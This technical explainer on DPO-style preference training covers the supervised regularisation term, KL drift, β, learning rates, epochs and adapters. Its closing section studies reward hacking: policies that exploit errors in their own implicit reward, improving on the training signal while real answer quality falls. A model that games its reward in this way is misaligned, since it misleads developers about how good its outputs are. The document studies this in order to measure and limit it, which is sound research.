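The left side measures how much of the push on the rejected response spills over to the preferred one. Without the supervised term, the limit on the right is always 1. (Razin and colleagues' CHES score changes sign at the same limit, with sums of hidden vectors in place of gradients.)

| Margin (nats) | Preference gradient | Supervised gradient | Limit on spillover |
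|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 1.02 |
| 30 | 0.0047 | 0.001 | 1.21 |
| 60 | 0.00025 | 0.001 | 5.04 |

The supervised gradient becomes larger than the preference gradient at a margin of about 46 nats. Below that margin, it prevents a decline only in pairs that were already close to the limit. At larger margins, it can reverse an earlier decline.

This calculation covers a single pair and probably understates the supervised term's effect on a whole dataset. Preferred responses to different prompts share features such as format and tone, so their supervised gradients partly add up across a batch. The DPO gradient subtracts g_l from g_w, which cancels much of what the two responses in a pair have in common.

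Liu and colleagues point out that β only scales each pair's DPO gradient, whereas the supervised term changes the gradient's direction. Increasing β therefore can't replace the supervised term.

### Protection against a wrong reward model

Liu and colleagues derived the supervised term from a problem that seems unrelated to imitation. The stored comparisons leave the rewards of many responses uncertain, so a policy that trusts one fitted reward model may move to responses that the model overrates. They instead look for the policy that does best against the least favourable reward model that still fits the data reasonably well:

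max over π, min over r of η · ( E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) + L(r).

L(r) is the Bradley-Terry loss of reward model r on the recorded choices, and η sets the weight of the policy's score relative to that loss. E_base[r] is the average reward under a baseline policy, needed because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Lowering a response's reward makes the fit worse where data are plentiful but not where the data don't cover the response, so a policy gains little by moving to unfamiliar responses.

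Three steps turn this into a practical loss:

1. Swap the order, so that the minimum over reward models comes first and the maximum over policies second.
2. For a fixed r, the best policy is π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z, as in the classical problem. The expression becomes η · ( β · log Z − E_base[r] ) + L(r).
3. Write r as β · log(π/π_ref) + β · log Z. The log Z terms cancel, L(r) becomes the DPO loss, and the rest is −ηβ · E_base[log π] plus a constant.

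The result is DPO plus a supervised loss on responses from the baseline policy, with a weight of ηβ and no division by length. The baseline can be the starting model or the distribution of preferred responses, which Liu and colleagues used in their experiments.

Their main theorem concerns the original problem, before the swap. It assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the true reward belongs to the class of reward models under consideration, and that all rewards lie between 0 and R. It also assumes that the data cover the policy π_c with which the trained policy is compared. More exactly, a reward model's average error when comparing π_c with the baseline must be at most C times its root-mean-square error on stored pairs. With N pairs, β = 1/√N and a suitable η that also shrinks as 1/√N, the trained policy's true reward falls short of π_c's by at most

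[ √6 · (1 + e^R)² · (C² + 1) · ι + 4 · KL(π_c ‖ π_ref) ] / (4√N)

with high probability, where ι grows with the size of the reward class.

Unlike DPO's guarantee, this one needs coverage of only one good policy. But with R = 5 and 64,000 pairs, the bound is at least 54, while no two policies can differ by more than 5 in reward. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee anything useful about a language model trained on a dataset of this size, though it does show why the supervised term should help and how the error shrinks with more data.

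### When the swap fails

Step 1 also requires the class of reward models to be compact and, roughly, convex, meaning that the class contains the average of any two of its models or something at least as good. Linear reward models meet this condition, but neural networks of a fixed size generally don't, because the average of two networks may not be a network of the same size.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, who propose a χ² penalty instead, built a case where the combined loss fails without convexity. The class contains only two reward functions, which disagree about two rare responses, A and B, to one of two prompts. With 1,000 stored pairs, that prompt looks like this:

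| Response | Probability under the starting model | True reward | Other candidate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | 0.0005 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.0005 | 0 | 1 |
| Poor | 0.499 | 0 | 0 |

Whatever the size of the dataset, there is at least a 6% chance that no stored pair contains A or B, because these responses become rarer as the dataset grows. When no pair contains either, both reward functions fit the data equally well. The supervised term doesn't break the tie at any weight, because the two corresponding policies are mirror images. Training may therefore produce the wrong policy. At β = 0.05, that policy outputs B 96% of the time and has an average true reward of 0.02 on this prompt, compared with 0.25 for the starting model and 0.5 for a policy that always gives the safe response.

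Huang and colleagues average their supervised term over samples from the starting model. Averaging over the stored preferred responses instead wouldn't help, because both policies give the safe and poor responses the same probabilities.

Adding the average of the two reward functions to the class would solve the problem. The average gives A and B a reward of 0.5 each. The combined loss would select it, and the policy would then give the safe response 99.8% of the time. The original problem, before the swap, doesn't need the average in the class, because its policy must do well against both reward functions at once.

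A larger β reduces the damage, but Huang and colleagues prove that a shortfall of at least 0.04/ln N remains, a bound that shrinks far more slowly than 1/√N. They conclude that DPO with a supervised term is not enough to mitigate over-optimization. Their construction shows that the guarantee can't hold for every class of models, but it is weaker evidence about practice because it allows only two policies and assumes that the tie is resolved unfavorably. A large language model can represent many policies between those two, and neither paper establishes whether training would find a cautious one.

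### Results on chat

Liu and colleagues tested the term on two chat models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One was based on Mistral and trained for one epoch on UltraFeedback, and the other was based on Gemma and trained for two epochs on a smaller mixture of preference data. They used held-out data to choose η, settling on 0.005 for both models. The supervised term has a weight of ηβ, so its gradient on log π(w) began at 1% of the preference gradient.

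Even this weak supervised term kept the log-probability of preferred responses well above its level under DPO alone. Answer quality improved less. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for the Mistral model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the Gemma model. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, the models trained with the term had win rates of 56% and 54% against DPO, but each comparison used only 150 prompts, so chance could explain both of these results.

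The higher log-probability is weak evidence that the Mistral model stayed close to its starting point, because other models wrote UltraFeedback's responses. Liu and colleagues did not report KL. Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment is better evidence that the supervised loss prevents harm, because the starting models wrote the responses themselves and the loss stopped refusals from falling.

More recently, Barla and colleagues used the combination as a baseline, which PEPO beat.

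### Conflicting results on mathematics

Math problems allow a stricter test because researchers can check the final answers. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found the supervised term crucial. They had Llama 2 70B Chat write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, then paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that didn't. They also added the dataset's human-written solution to the preferred ones so that every problem had at least one. This produced 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round. They set β to 0.1, divided the supervised loss by length and gave it a weight of 1, five times the weight in the worked example.

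Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, found the opposite in their main setting. Their models solved problems over up to six turns, writing Python code and reading its output. The starting model was Gemma 1.1 7B after three epochs of supervised training on about 510,000 solutions written by a larger model. In each of three rounds, they drew 20 solutions per problem from the current model and 10 from the previous one, then paired a correct solution with an incorrect one. Their version of DPO excludes the code's output from the loss because the model didn't write it.

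The table gives GSM8K accuracy for both studies.

| Study | Starting model | Rounds | Before | DPO | DPO with supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | Llama 2 70B Chat | 1 | 55.6% | 61.8% | 73.1% |
| Pang and colleagues | The same, after supervised training on the preferred solutions | 1 | 65.2% | 60.3% | 73.1% |
| Xiong and colleagues | Gemma 7B after 100 supervised steps | 1 | 50.8% | 57.8% | 61.0% |
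| Xiong and colleagues | Gemma 7B after three supervised epochs | 3 | 77.5% | 83.9% | 81.7% |

On MATH, a harder set of problems, the supervised term lowered the accuracy of Xiong and colleagues' fully trained model from 51.2% to 49.5% but raised their barely trained model's accuracy from 27.9% to 30.1%.

Pang and colleagues' results show that supervised training before DPO doesn't replace a supervised term during preference training. Supervised training on the preferred solutions alone reached 65.2% accuracy, and running DPO afterwards lowered it to 60.3%. Training on both losses at once reached 73.1%. The preferred solutions became less likely under plain DPO, especially after the supervised stage, and more likely when the supervised term was included.

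The supervised loss may do more in these runs than hold the model in place. Supervised training alone added 9.6 points to the original model's accuracy and DPO alone added 6.2, for a total of 15.8, close to the 17.5 points from the combined loss. Much of the gain could therefore come from learning to imitate correct solutions. However, the supervised loss also raised the probability of incorrect solutions almost as much as that of correct ones, and adding the preference term corrected this.

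Xiong and colleagues attribute the conflict to how much the starting model has already been trained on the task, with imitation helping a barely trained model more than a well-trained one. Their own barely trained model and the original Llama 2 Chat fit this account. Pang and colleagues' second row fits less well, because the term helped even after supervised training on the task. But that model was still at 65.2%, and later rounds of the combined method reached 81.6%, so it may also have had much room to improve.

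The number of rounds is another possible explanation. The term helped in every one-round comparison in the table and hurt in the only three-round comparison. Xiong and colleagues didn't report one-round results for the fully trained model with the term, or three-round results for the barely trained one, so the effect of the starting model can't be separated from the effect of the number of rounds. Pang and colleagues ran four rounds with the term, and accuracy rose in each, but they included a comparison with plain DPO only in the first.

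Repetition could matter because each round learns from the previous model's samples. With the term, Xiong and colleagues' accuracy peaked in the second round. They argue that imitation concentrated the model on fewer kinds of solution, leaving the next round with less varied pairs. Their evidence is the average log-probability 200 steps into the third round:

| Training | Preferred | Rejected | Gap |
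|---|---|---|---|
| Without the supervised term | −166 | −350 | 184 |
| With the supervised term | −126 | −222 | 96 |

Log-probabilities were higher with the supervised term, and the increase was larger for rejected solutions than for preferred ones, so the gap between them almost halved. This is consistent with a more concentrated model. But by the third round each run was training on solutions from its own earlier models, so the two rows cover different texts, and a difference in solution length could explain part of the change. A direct measure of how varied the samples were would be better evidence.

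But the version with the lower preferred log-probability was more accurate on both benchmarks, so limiting displacement again didn't produce a better model.

The two teams' training schedules also differed. Pang and colleagues used a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁷ for up to 5,000 steps of 16 pairs. Xiong and colleagues used 4 × 10⁻⁷, and their best models usually came after 150 to 600 steps of 32 pairs. In preliminary runs at 10⁻⁶, their model's reasoning collapsed after a few steps. If Xiong and colleagues' gentler schedule had already limited how far the model moved, the supervised term would have had less damage to prevent but would still have affected variety.

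The benefit in Liu and colleagues' theorem is protection against a wrong reward model, which probably explains little of these results. Both teams scored solutions by checking the final answer, which leaves much less room for error than a learned reward. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the term, because it is conservative, may even have limited accuracy on the trained task.

Liu and colleagues found that adding the supervised loss improved mathematics, even though they didn't train specifically on it. With the loss weighted at 0.2 and divided by length, their Gemma chat model scored 49.9% on GSM8K, compared with 45.3% for DPO alone and 45.4% before training. DPO alone barely changed accuracy, so the supervised loss did more than prevent a decline. On a set of basic Python problems, both methods scored 54.2%.

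### Losses with the term built in

CPO, SLiC-HF and ORPO differ in how they balance the supervised term against the preference term. In SLiC-HF, the ranking gradient on log π(w) is 1 until the gap between the two responses reaches the target δ, then drops to zero, leaving only the supervised term. In CPO, the ranking gradient shrinks gradually, as in DPO, while the supervised gradient stays at λ. Neither formula divides by length, so for a 200-token response, the same λ gives a supervised gradient 200 times as large as in the combined DPO loss above.

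In ORPO, the supervised term is the main force that moves the model away from its starting point. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) intended ORPO to replace the separate supervised stage, so their main runs started from pretrained models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. They multiplied the preference term by λ, which they set between 0.1 and 0.25. If both responses have an average log-probability of −1 per token and λ is 0.1, the gradient on the preferred response's average log-probability is 1 from the supervised term and 0.08 from the preference term. The supervised term is therefore about 13 times as strong as the preference term from the first step, whereas in the DPO example it began 50 times weaker.

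Hong and colleagues added the preference term because imitation alone didn't separate good responses from bad ones. When they fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the preferred responses in Anthropic's dialogue data, the rejected responses became more likely at a similar rate to the preferred ones. Pang and colleagues later saw much the same with incorrect solutions.

They also varied λ while training Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback:

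| λ | Preferred responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | more likely | no decrease |
| 0.5 | more likely | less likely |
| 1.0 | less likely | less likely |

At λ = 1, preferred responses lost probability even with the supervised term at full strength. The model did worse than the λ = 0.1 version on mathematics, reasoning and information extraction, but better on roleplay, the humanities and science questions. With OPT-350M on the dialogue data, preferred responses kept gaining probability at λ = 1, so the right weight also depends on the model and data.

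Hong and colleagues also found some support for the concern about variety. They sampled five answers per prompt and measured the cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings, where 1 means they point in the same direction. For Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), the average was 0.89 after ORPO and 0.80 after supervised training followed by DPO. For Llama 2 7B, the averages were much closer, at 0.90 and 0.89. The two procedures differ in more than the supervised term, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the lost variety comes from imitation.

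## How much of the restraint comes from small steps, few epochs and early stopping?

Preference training is usually short, which limits how far the loss can move the model. Meng and colleagues made one pass over about 64,000 pairs in batches of 128, or about 500 updates. Even when the DPO loss is minimized only at an infinite margin, a run this short ends at a finite one. The size of that margin depends on the size and number of the steps and on how quickly the gradient from each pair shrinks.

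### A push that fades but never stops

Take a model with one adjustable parameter and a single preference pair. Let g be the amount by which the margin m changes when the parameter changes by one unit. A step of gradient descent on the DPO loss, with learning rate η, then raises the margin by about

η · g² · β · σ(−βm).

One factor of g comes from the gradient of the loss, and the other converts the change in the parameter into a change in the margin. Write u = βm and treat the steps as continuous time t. The rule becomes du/dt = η g² β² / (1 + e^u), and integrating from u = 0 gives

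u + e^u − 1 = s, where s = η g² β² t.

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) derives an equivalent formula for the time a run needs to reach a given margin. The table shows how slowly u grows with the scaled training time s.

| s | u | Margin at β = 0.1 (nats) | Weight on the pair, σ(−u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 22 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 46 | 0.010 |
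| 1,000 | 6.9 | 69 | 0.001 |

Each tenfold increase in training adds only about 23 nats to the margin. If the weight had stayed at its initial 0.5, the margin at s = 1,000 would be 5,000 nats. Kruzhilov also trained with a loss whose weight does stay constant, the limit of a rescaled DPO loss as β goes to zero, and found it less stable than every run with a positive β.

In a real network, g changes during training. Kruzhilov's estimate of it rose from about 250 to more than 360 within the first epoch of two runs, and this increase offsets part of the slowdown. The net effect was still a slowdown in the 1,000-epoch GPT-2 run described in the section on displacement. The gap between preferred and rejected responses widened by 0.43 nats per epoch up to epoch 100 and by 0.08 per epoch after that, and it was still widening at the end.

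### When stopping early equals a KL penalty

In one special case, the number of steps does exactly the job of β. Suppose every response has a fixed reward r(y), and each update multiplies the response's probability by exp(η · r(y)) before rescaling all the probabilities to add up to one. This is the multiplicative-weights algorithm. Starting from the reference model, T updates give

π_T(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( ηT · r(y) ) / Z,

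which is the solution of the KL-penalized objective with β = 1/(ηT). In the first section's three-response example with η = 0.25, four updates produce the β = 1 solution, with a KL of 0.11 nats, and sixteen produce the β = 0.25 solution, with a KL of 0.60. The policy passes through the ideal solution for every strength of penalty, from the strongest to the weakest, and the stopping time picks one of them.

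Several assumptions behind this result fail for a neural network trained with DPO. The reward isn't fixed, because the size of each pair's update depends on the current margin. The loss includes only two responses per prompt, so it doesn't specify how the probabilities of other responses should change. Responses also share parameters, so raising the probability of one changes the probabilities of others.

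Ordinary gradient steps differ from multiplicative weights even when every response has its own free score. In gradient ascent on the expected reward, a response's score moves in proportion to its current probability, so the scores of rare responses barely move at first. Suppose there are two responses, one with a starting probability of 0.1% and a reward of 1, and the other with a reward of 0. When the step sizes add up to 7, multiplicative weights have raised the rare response's probability to 52%, while gradient ascent has left it at about 0.1%.

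Stopping training early therefore limits how far a network moves from its starting point, but doesn't guarantee the highest reward possible at that distance. It also sets the same stopping time for all pairs, which Fisch and colleagues pointed out as a drawback.

### β also sets the speed

The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the margin m is −βσ(−βm), so β multiplies every update. With a smaller β, the gradient shrinks more slowly as the margin grows, but each step is also smaller. Kruzhilov measured the combined effect by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct for six epochs on HelpSteer3, a set of about 36,000 human-judged pairs. The runs used plain stochastic gradient descent with a fixed peak learning rate of 0.0002. For each β, the table gives results from the epoch at which the model ranked held-out pairs most accurately. The KL is reverse KL, estimated from eight fresh samples on each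 of 256 prompts.

| β | KL per token (nats) | Mean held-out margin (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 |
| 0.003 | 0.99 | 152 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 |

As β increases down the table, drift rises 25-fold and then falls 100-fold. β is therefore not simply the strength of a pull towards the reference model, which would make drift fall steadily. The margin doesn't determine the drift either, since the mean margins at β = 0.001 and β = 0.04 are almost equal but the β = 0.001 policy has moved nearly three times as far in KL.

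Kruzhilov explains the rise and fall by assuming that training on a pair effectively ends when βσ(−βm) drops below a threshold κ. The threshold stands for everything that stops a real run: noise in the gradients, the decay of the learning rate and the limited number of steps. Solving for the margin gives

m* = (1/β) · ln( β/κ − 1 ), for β > 2κ.

The gradient is β/2 at the start of training, so if β is 2κ or less, the gradient is already at or below the threshold before the first step. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. As β increases beyond it, m* rises to a peak at β ≈ 4.6κ and then declines roughly as ln(β/κ)/β. The observed peak implies that κ is about 0.0006, so the dead zone covers values of β below about 0.0012.

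The formula reproduces the shape of the sweep well, but its threshold comes from that same sweep, so the position of the peak is fitted rather than predicted. The heights don't match without a further adjustment. At β = 0.0025, the formula gives a margin of 429 nats, while the measured average is 152.

With a fixed amount of training and no threshold, the margin shows the same rise and fall as β increases. In the one-parameter formula, the margin is about η g² β t / 2 when s is small, so it grows with β. When s is large, it is about ln(s)/β, which shrinks as β grows. The margin is largest at exactly u = 2.

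This version also accounts for what happens inside the dead zone. Kruzhilov gives an initial g of about 250 and learning rates that add up to about 0.91 over the whole run. With these values, the formula predicts margins of 14 and 28 nats for β = 0.0005 and 0.001, close to the measured 16 and 28. It is much less accurate at β = 0.01, where it predicts 162 nats against a measured average of 75, probably because one margin can't represent pairs that the model learns at very different speeds. In these runs, the models with the smallest β seem to have learned too slowly to finish before training ended, and longer training would probably have moved them further.

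### What Adam changes

Most preference training uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. A constant factor in the gradient, such as β, therefore cancels out unless the gradients are so small that the constant added to the denominator for stability dominates. Kruzhilov estimates that, at the start of training, this constant halves the step when β is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback and about 10⁻⁵ for a Mamba-2 model. The usual range for DPO is 0.01 to 0.2, thousands of times higher.

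With Adam at ordinary settings, the rising half of the curve should therefore disappear, and drift should only fall as β increases. This agrees with Meng and colleagues' experiment with Adam, in which a larger β reduced KL for both DPO and SimPO. It also supports the earlier suggestion that β restrains both methods by making the gradient from each pair shrink sooner.

But the same division weakens the slowdown that comes from the pairs' shrinking weights. When all the weights shrink together, Adam scales the gradient back up, so in the one-parameter model the margin would keep growing at a nearly steady rate. In real training, the gradients of different batches agree less as their common signal fades, which does shorten Adam's steps. Even so, the learning-rate schedule, which typically decays towards zero by the end of the run, probably matters more under Adam than under plain gradient descent.

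### Equal losses can hide different amounts of drift

The DPO loss depends on β and the margin only through their product, u. A margin of 100 nats at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 nats at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313. Kruzhilov looked for this effect in training by doubling β and halving the learning rate, which keeps the parameter updates the same size at equal u. The run with the larger β gains u faster at first, then slows, and the other run catches up in u at a larger margin. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B after six epochs on UltraFeedback, averaged over four seeds.

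| | β = 0.01, learning rate 0.001 | β = 0.02, learning rate 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out DPO loss | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| KL per token (nats) | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | 48.6% | 62.4% |

The two runs' loss curves look the same, yet one policy drifted three times as far and scored 14 points lower. (Qwen2.5-14B was the judge, so the scores aren't comparable with the GPT-4 results in earlier sections.) In a similar pair of runs on HelpSteer3, the KL differed by a factor of about 10. With a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model, where β differed threefold, the KL differed by a factor of 6 to 8. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the loss curves didn't coincide, and the KL differed by a factor of 2 to 3.

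Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the loss by β and subtract a constant:

(1/β) · ln( (1 + e^(−βm)) / 2 ).

This loss has the same optimum as DPO, but β no longer multiplies the gradient, and runs with different margins have different losses. The change doesn't itself restrain the model. With plain gradient descent, it is equivalent to using a different learning rate, and after Kruzhilov rescaled the learning rate to match, the two losses produced similar validation curves and benchmark scores.

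### How small the steps have to be

Meng and colleagues listed a small learning rate first among their explanations for SimPO's low KL. They searched four rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ for each method and reported that the choice greatly affects benchmark results. For SimPO, they chose 3 × 10⁻⁷ for Mistral-7B Base, 5 × 10⁻⁷ for Mistral-7B Instruct, 6 × 10⁻⁷ for Llama 3 8B Base and 10⁻⁶ for Llama 3 8B Instruct. They used 2 × 10⁻⁵ for supervised fine-tuning, 20 to 67 times the SimPO rates.

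Other teams have found that contrastive losses fail at learning rates not far above these. Çağatan and Akgün's offline SimPO runs and the mathematics runs by Xiong and colleagues, both described earlier, failed at 10⁻⁶ but worked at less than half that rate. RRHF remained stable with a fixed pool at 2 × 10⁻⁵, so the need for tiny steps seems to come from losses that keep lowering the probability of rejected responses.

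These results are good evidence that larger steps can ruin a contrastive run. They are weaker evidence about drift in models that train successfully, because the learning-rate searches measured quality, not KL. Researchers also choose the settings with the best benchmark scores and publish the KL of the resulting models, so a "reasonably small" KL is partly the result of discarding runs that moved too far.

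A small learning rate limits quite tightly how far the weights can move. At a peak rate of 10⁻⁶, with warm-up and decay, the rates in a 500-update run add up to about 0.00025, and Adam rarely moves a parameter much further than that total. But behaviour can change a lot even when the weights move very little. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B by reinforcement learning on mathematics for 272 updates with AdamW at a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. The weight matrices changed by about 0.07% in norm, yet accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 51% to 78%. This was online training with a weak KL penalty, so it isn't direct evidence about offline methods.

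The same experiments show that the effect of a learning rate depends on the optimizer. At the same rate, AdamW produced more KL than Muon, a newer optimizer. When each used its best rate, Muon changed the weights of Qwen3-1.7B about 3.6 times as much as AdamW did, measured by norm. Across their runs, Zhao and colleagues found that KL from the starting policy was a better guide to forgetting than the learning rate or the size of the weight change.

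Small steps are not always enough. In Çağatan and Akgün's online runs with Pythia 2.8B, models trained without a reference model over-optimized even at the lowest learning rate.

### What additional epochs contribute

Meng and colleagues tried one, two and three epochs and found that one generally worked best for every method, so they used one throughout. Kruzhilov's runs show KL growing as training continues. The table covers five of them, all with plain gradient descent. The first two rows are averages over four seeds, and the others are single runs.

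| Data and model | β | KL per token, epoch 1 | KL per token, epoch 6 | Held-out loss, epoch 1 | Held-out loss, epoch 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Qwen3-4B | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.554 | 0.521 |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen3-4B | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.552 | 0.522 |
| UltraFeedback, Ministral 3B | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.678 | 0.662 |
| HelpSteer3, Qwen3-4B | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.589 | 0.583 |
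| Anthropic dialogues, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.005 | 2.29 | 4.06 | 0.642 | 0.661 |

The first epoch accounts for between 27% and 59% of the final KL. In both UltraFeedback runs with Qwen3-4B, more than half of the six-epoch drift had already happened halfway through the first epoch. Stopping after one pass therefore cuts drift by roughly a factor of two to four compared with six passes. That is a real restraint, but smaller than the effect of β, which alone moved KL by a factor of 100 in the HelpSteer3 sweep. (The figures probably differ somewhat from those of a true one-epoch run, whose learning rate would already have decayed by the end of that epoch.)

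A model can also drift far from its starting distribution in a single epoch. Song and colleagues' DPO models did, as did the Qwen2.5-3B run, which reached 2.3 nats per token.

Extra epochs can harm a model more than you would expect from the added KL. In Pipano and colleagues' summarization runs, the DPO model was slightly better than its starting model after one epoch and much worse after four. Quality can even peak before the first epoch ends.

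### Held-out loss and accuracy as stopping signals

The loss and ranking accuracy on held-out pairs are the early-stopping signals that take the least compute, but neither tracks drift well. In the HelpSteer3 run in the table, the held-out loss fell by about 1% between the first and last epochs while KL nearly quadrupled. In the first UltraFeedback run, the loss fell only from 0.526 to 0.521 between epochs 3 and 6, while KL rose from 0.64 to 0.81. Both losses rose briefly along the way, but stopping only after a sustained rise would have let both runs continue.

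On the Anthropic dialogues, the held-out loss was lowest at epoch 2 and kept rising after that. KL was 2.7 nats per token at that point, and stopping then would have avoided a third of the final drift. A rising held-out loss is therefore a reasonable sign that the model has begun to overfit the comparisons, but the policy may already be far from its starting point by the time it appears.

Ranking accuracy can improve while the model's answers get worse. When Meng and colleagues increased SimPO's target margin, the share of held-out pairs that the model ranked correctly kept rising, while the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. Liu, Liu and Cohan's model trained without a reference also ranked pairs better than DPO but wrote worse answers. Both signals are computed on two stored responses per prompt, and a policy can rank those correctly while writing something else, as the example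 of two policies with equal DPO loss showed.

A better way to decide when to stop is to sample fresh text from the policy, estimate reverse KL on it and judge its quality. Kruzhilov's KL estimate used 2,048 responses per checkpoint, which takes modest compute for a small model. KL alone isn't enough to find the best stopping point, because training is meant to cause some drift. Comparing it with quality shows when a run keeps drifting without getting better at the task.

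### Low-rank adapters

Many teams save memory by training adapters instead of the whole model. The most common kind, LoRA, freezes each weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices, which limits the rank of the change, often to 16. Training fewer than 1% of the parameters seems likely to restrain drift.

The models in Kruzhilov's results were all trained with low-rank adapters, which did not tightly limit drift in the output. For Qwen3-4B, the adapters had rank 16 and 33 million parameters, about 0.8% of the model, yet the policy moved 1 nat per token from the starting model on HelpSteer3, or 400 nats over a 400-token answer. The Qwen2.5-3B run ended at 4.1 nats per token. A rank limit restricts the directions in which a weight matrix can change but not the size of the change, and changes in a few directions can be enough to alter every response.

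Limiting an adapter's rank may also restrict training less than the parameter count suggests. Zhao and colleagues trained all the weights with reinforcement learning and measured the stable rank of the changes, which is roughly the number of directions that carry most of the change. With AdamW it was between 5 and 19, although nothing in the training required it to be low. If preference training behaves similarly, a rank-16 adapter could capture much of what full training would do.

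Kruzhilov didn't run the same recipe with all the weights trainable, so adapters may still reduce drift at a given learning rate and number of steps. Teams often raise the learning rate when they switch to adapters, which could cancel any reduction.

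## When does further drift turn into reward hacking?

Drift becomes harmful when a policy keeps improving on its training signal while its answers get worse. In the classical method, researchers can see the reward model's score keep rising while human ratings of the same answers fall. Offline methods such as DPO have no separate reward model, so it is less obvious what the policy could be exploiting.

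Reward hacking in DPO exploits errors in a reward that the policy itself contains. The derivation of DPO equates the reward of a response y with β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ). Training fits this implicit reward to the stored comparisons, but the formula also assigns a reward to every other response, and the data do not constrain those values. If the implicit reward overrates some kind of answer that is rare in the data, the policy already produces more of it, because the reward is computed from the policy's own probabilities. The same error in a classical reward model does no harm until a later stage of training exploits it.

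Drift can turn into reward hacking even when the judgements are unbiased. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to make three choices in a row, each from three options, so there were 27 possible sequences. They first trained it to imitate three of the sequences, then trained it on a single comparison between two of those three. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, and the probability of the two compared sequences fell. The outcome varied a lot between repeated DPO runs.

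The team also suggests why a small β makes this worse. For a language model, the value V of a partly written response depends on the value Q of every token that could come next, including tokens that never follow that text in the data:

V = β · log Σ exp( Q / β ).

As β shrinks, V approaches the largest Q. Suppose three possible next tokens are all worth 0, but the model overestimates the value of one by 1. This raises V by 0.45 at β = 1 and by 0.89 at β = 0.1. With a small β, an error about one unseen continuation therefore carries over almost in full to the estimated value of the text before it.

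### Quality rises and then falls

To find out when further drift starts to hurt, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They trained each size with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β, making 63 combinations in all. Every model first went through supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

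With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL grew. Runs with a small β did best after about a quarter of their single epoch, then declined in quality while KL kept rising. At 128 pairs per update, that peak came after about 180 updates, soon after the learning rate finished warming up at update 150. The team evaluated few checkpoints per run, so the true peak may lie somewhat earlier or later.

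IPO reached lower KL than DPO at the same β and over-optimized less. SLiC behaved much like DPO, although its loss, like IPO's, stops increasing the margin once it reaches a target. IPO's advantage may therefore come from reducing margins that exceed the target, which SLiC doesn't do. The earlier experiments with generalized preference losses showed less difference between losses, with similar peak quality at similar KL.

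Model size mattered more. At the same β, the 1B model reached much higher KL than the larger ones, began to over-optimize almost immediately and never performed well. The 6.9B model gained more quality relative to its drift, and with IPO it showed little or no over-optimization.

With 256 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so differences between individual runs are weak evidence. The overall pattern is much better supported because it recurred across losses and model sizes. It also appeared in Gemma 2 2B trained with DPO and SLiC on Anthropic's dialogue data.

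Win rates also rose and then fell as likelihood displacement increased, which the team measured as the drop in log-probability of held-out preferred responses. Among models of the same size, neither training loss nor accuracy at ranking stored pairs predicted win rate.

### The shape of the decline

Rafailov and colleagues fitted their results with a curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found for classical reward models:

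R(d) = d · ( a − b · ln d ), where d = √KL.

R is the gain in quality, for which they substituted GPT-4's win rates, and a and b are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d* = exp(a/b − 1). Relative to that peak, the curve always has the same shape:

R(d) / R(d*) = (d/d*) · ( 1 − ln(d/d*) ).

| KL as a multiple of its value at the peak | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|
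| 1/16 | 60% |
| 1/4 | 85% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 7.4 | 0% |

If this curve is right, a developer who stops at a quarter of the best KL loses 15% of the possible gain, while one who stops at four times the best KL loses 39%. Stopping too early is therefore safer than stopping too late by the same factor.

The logarithmic formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL fitted about as well. The data therefore support a peak on the √KL scale but are only modest evidence for the exact formula.

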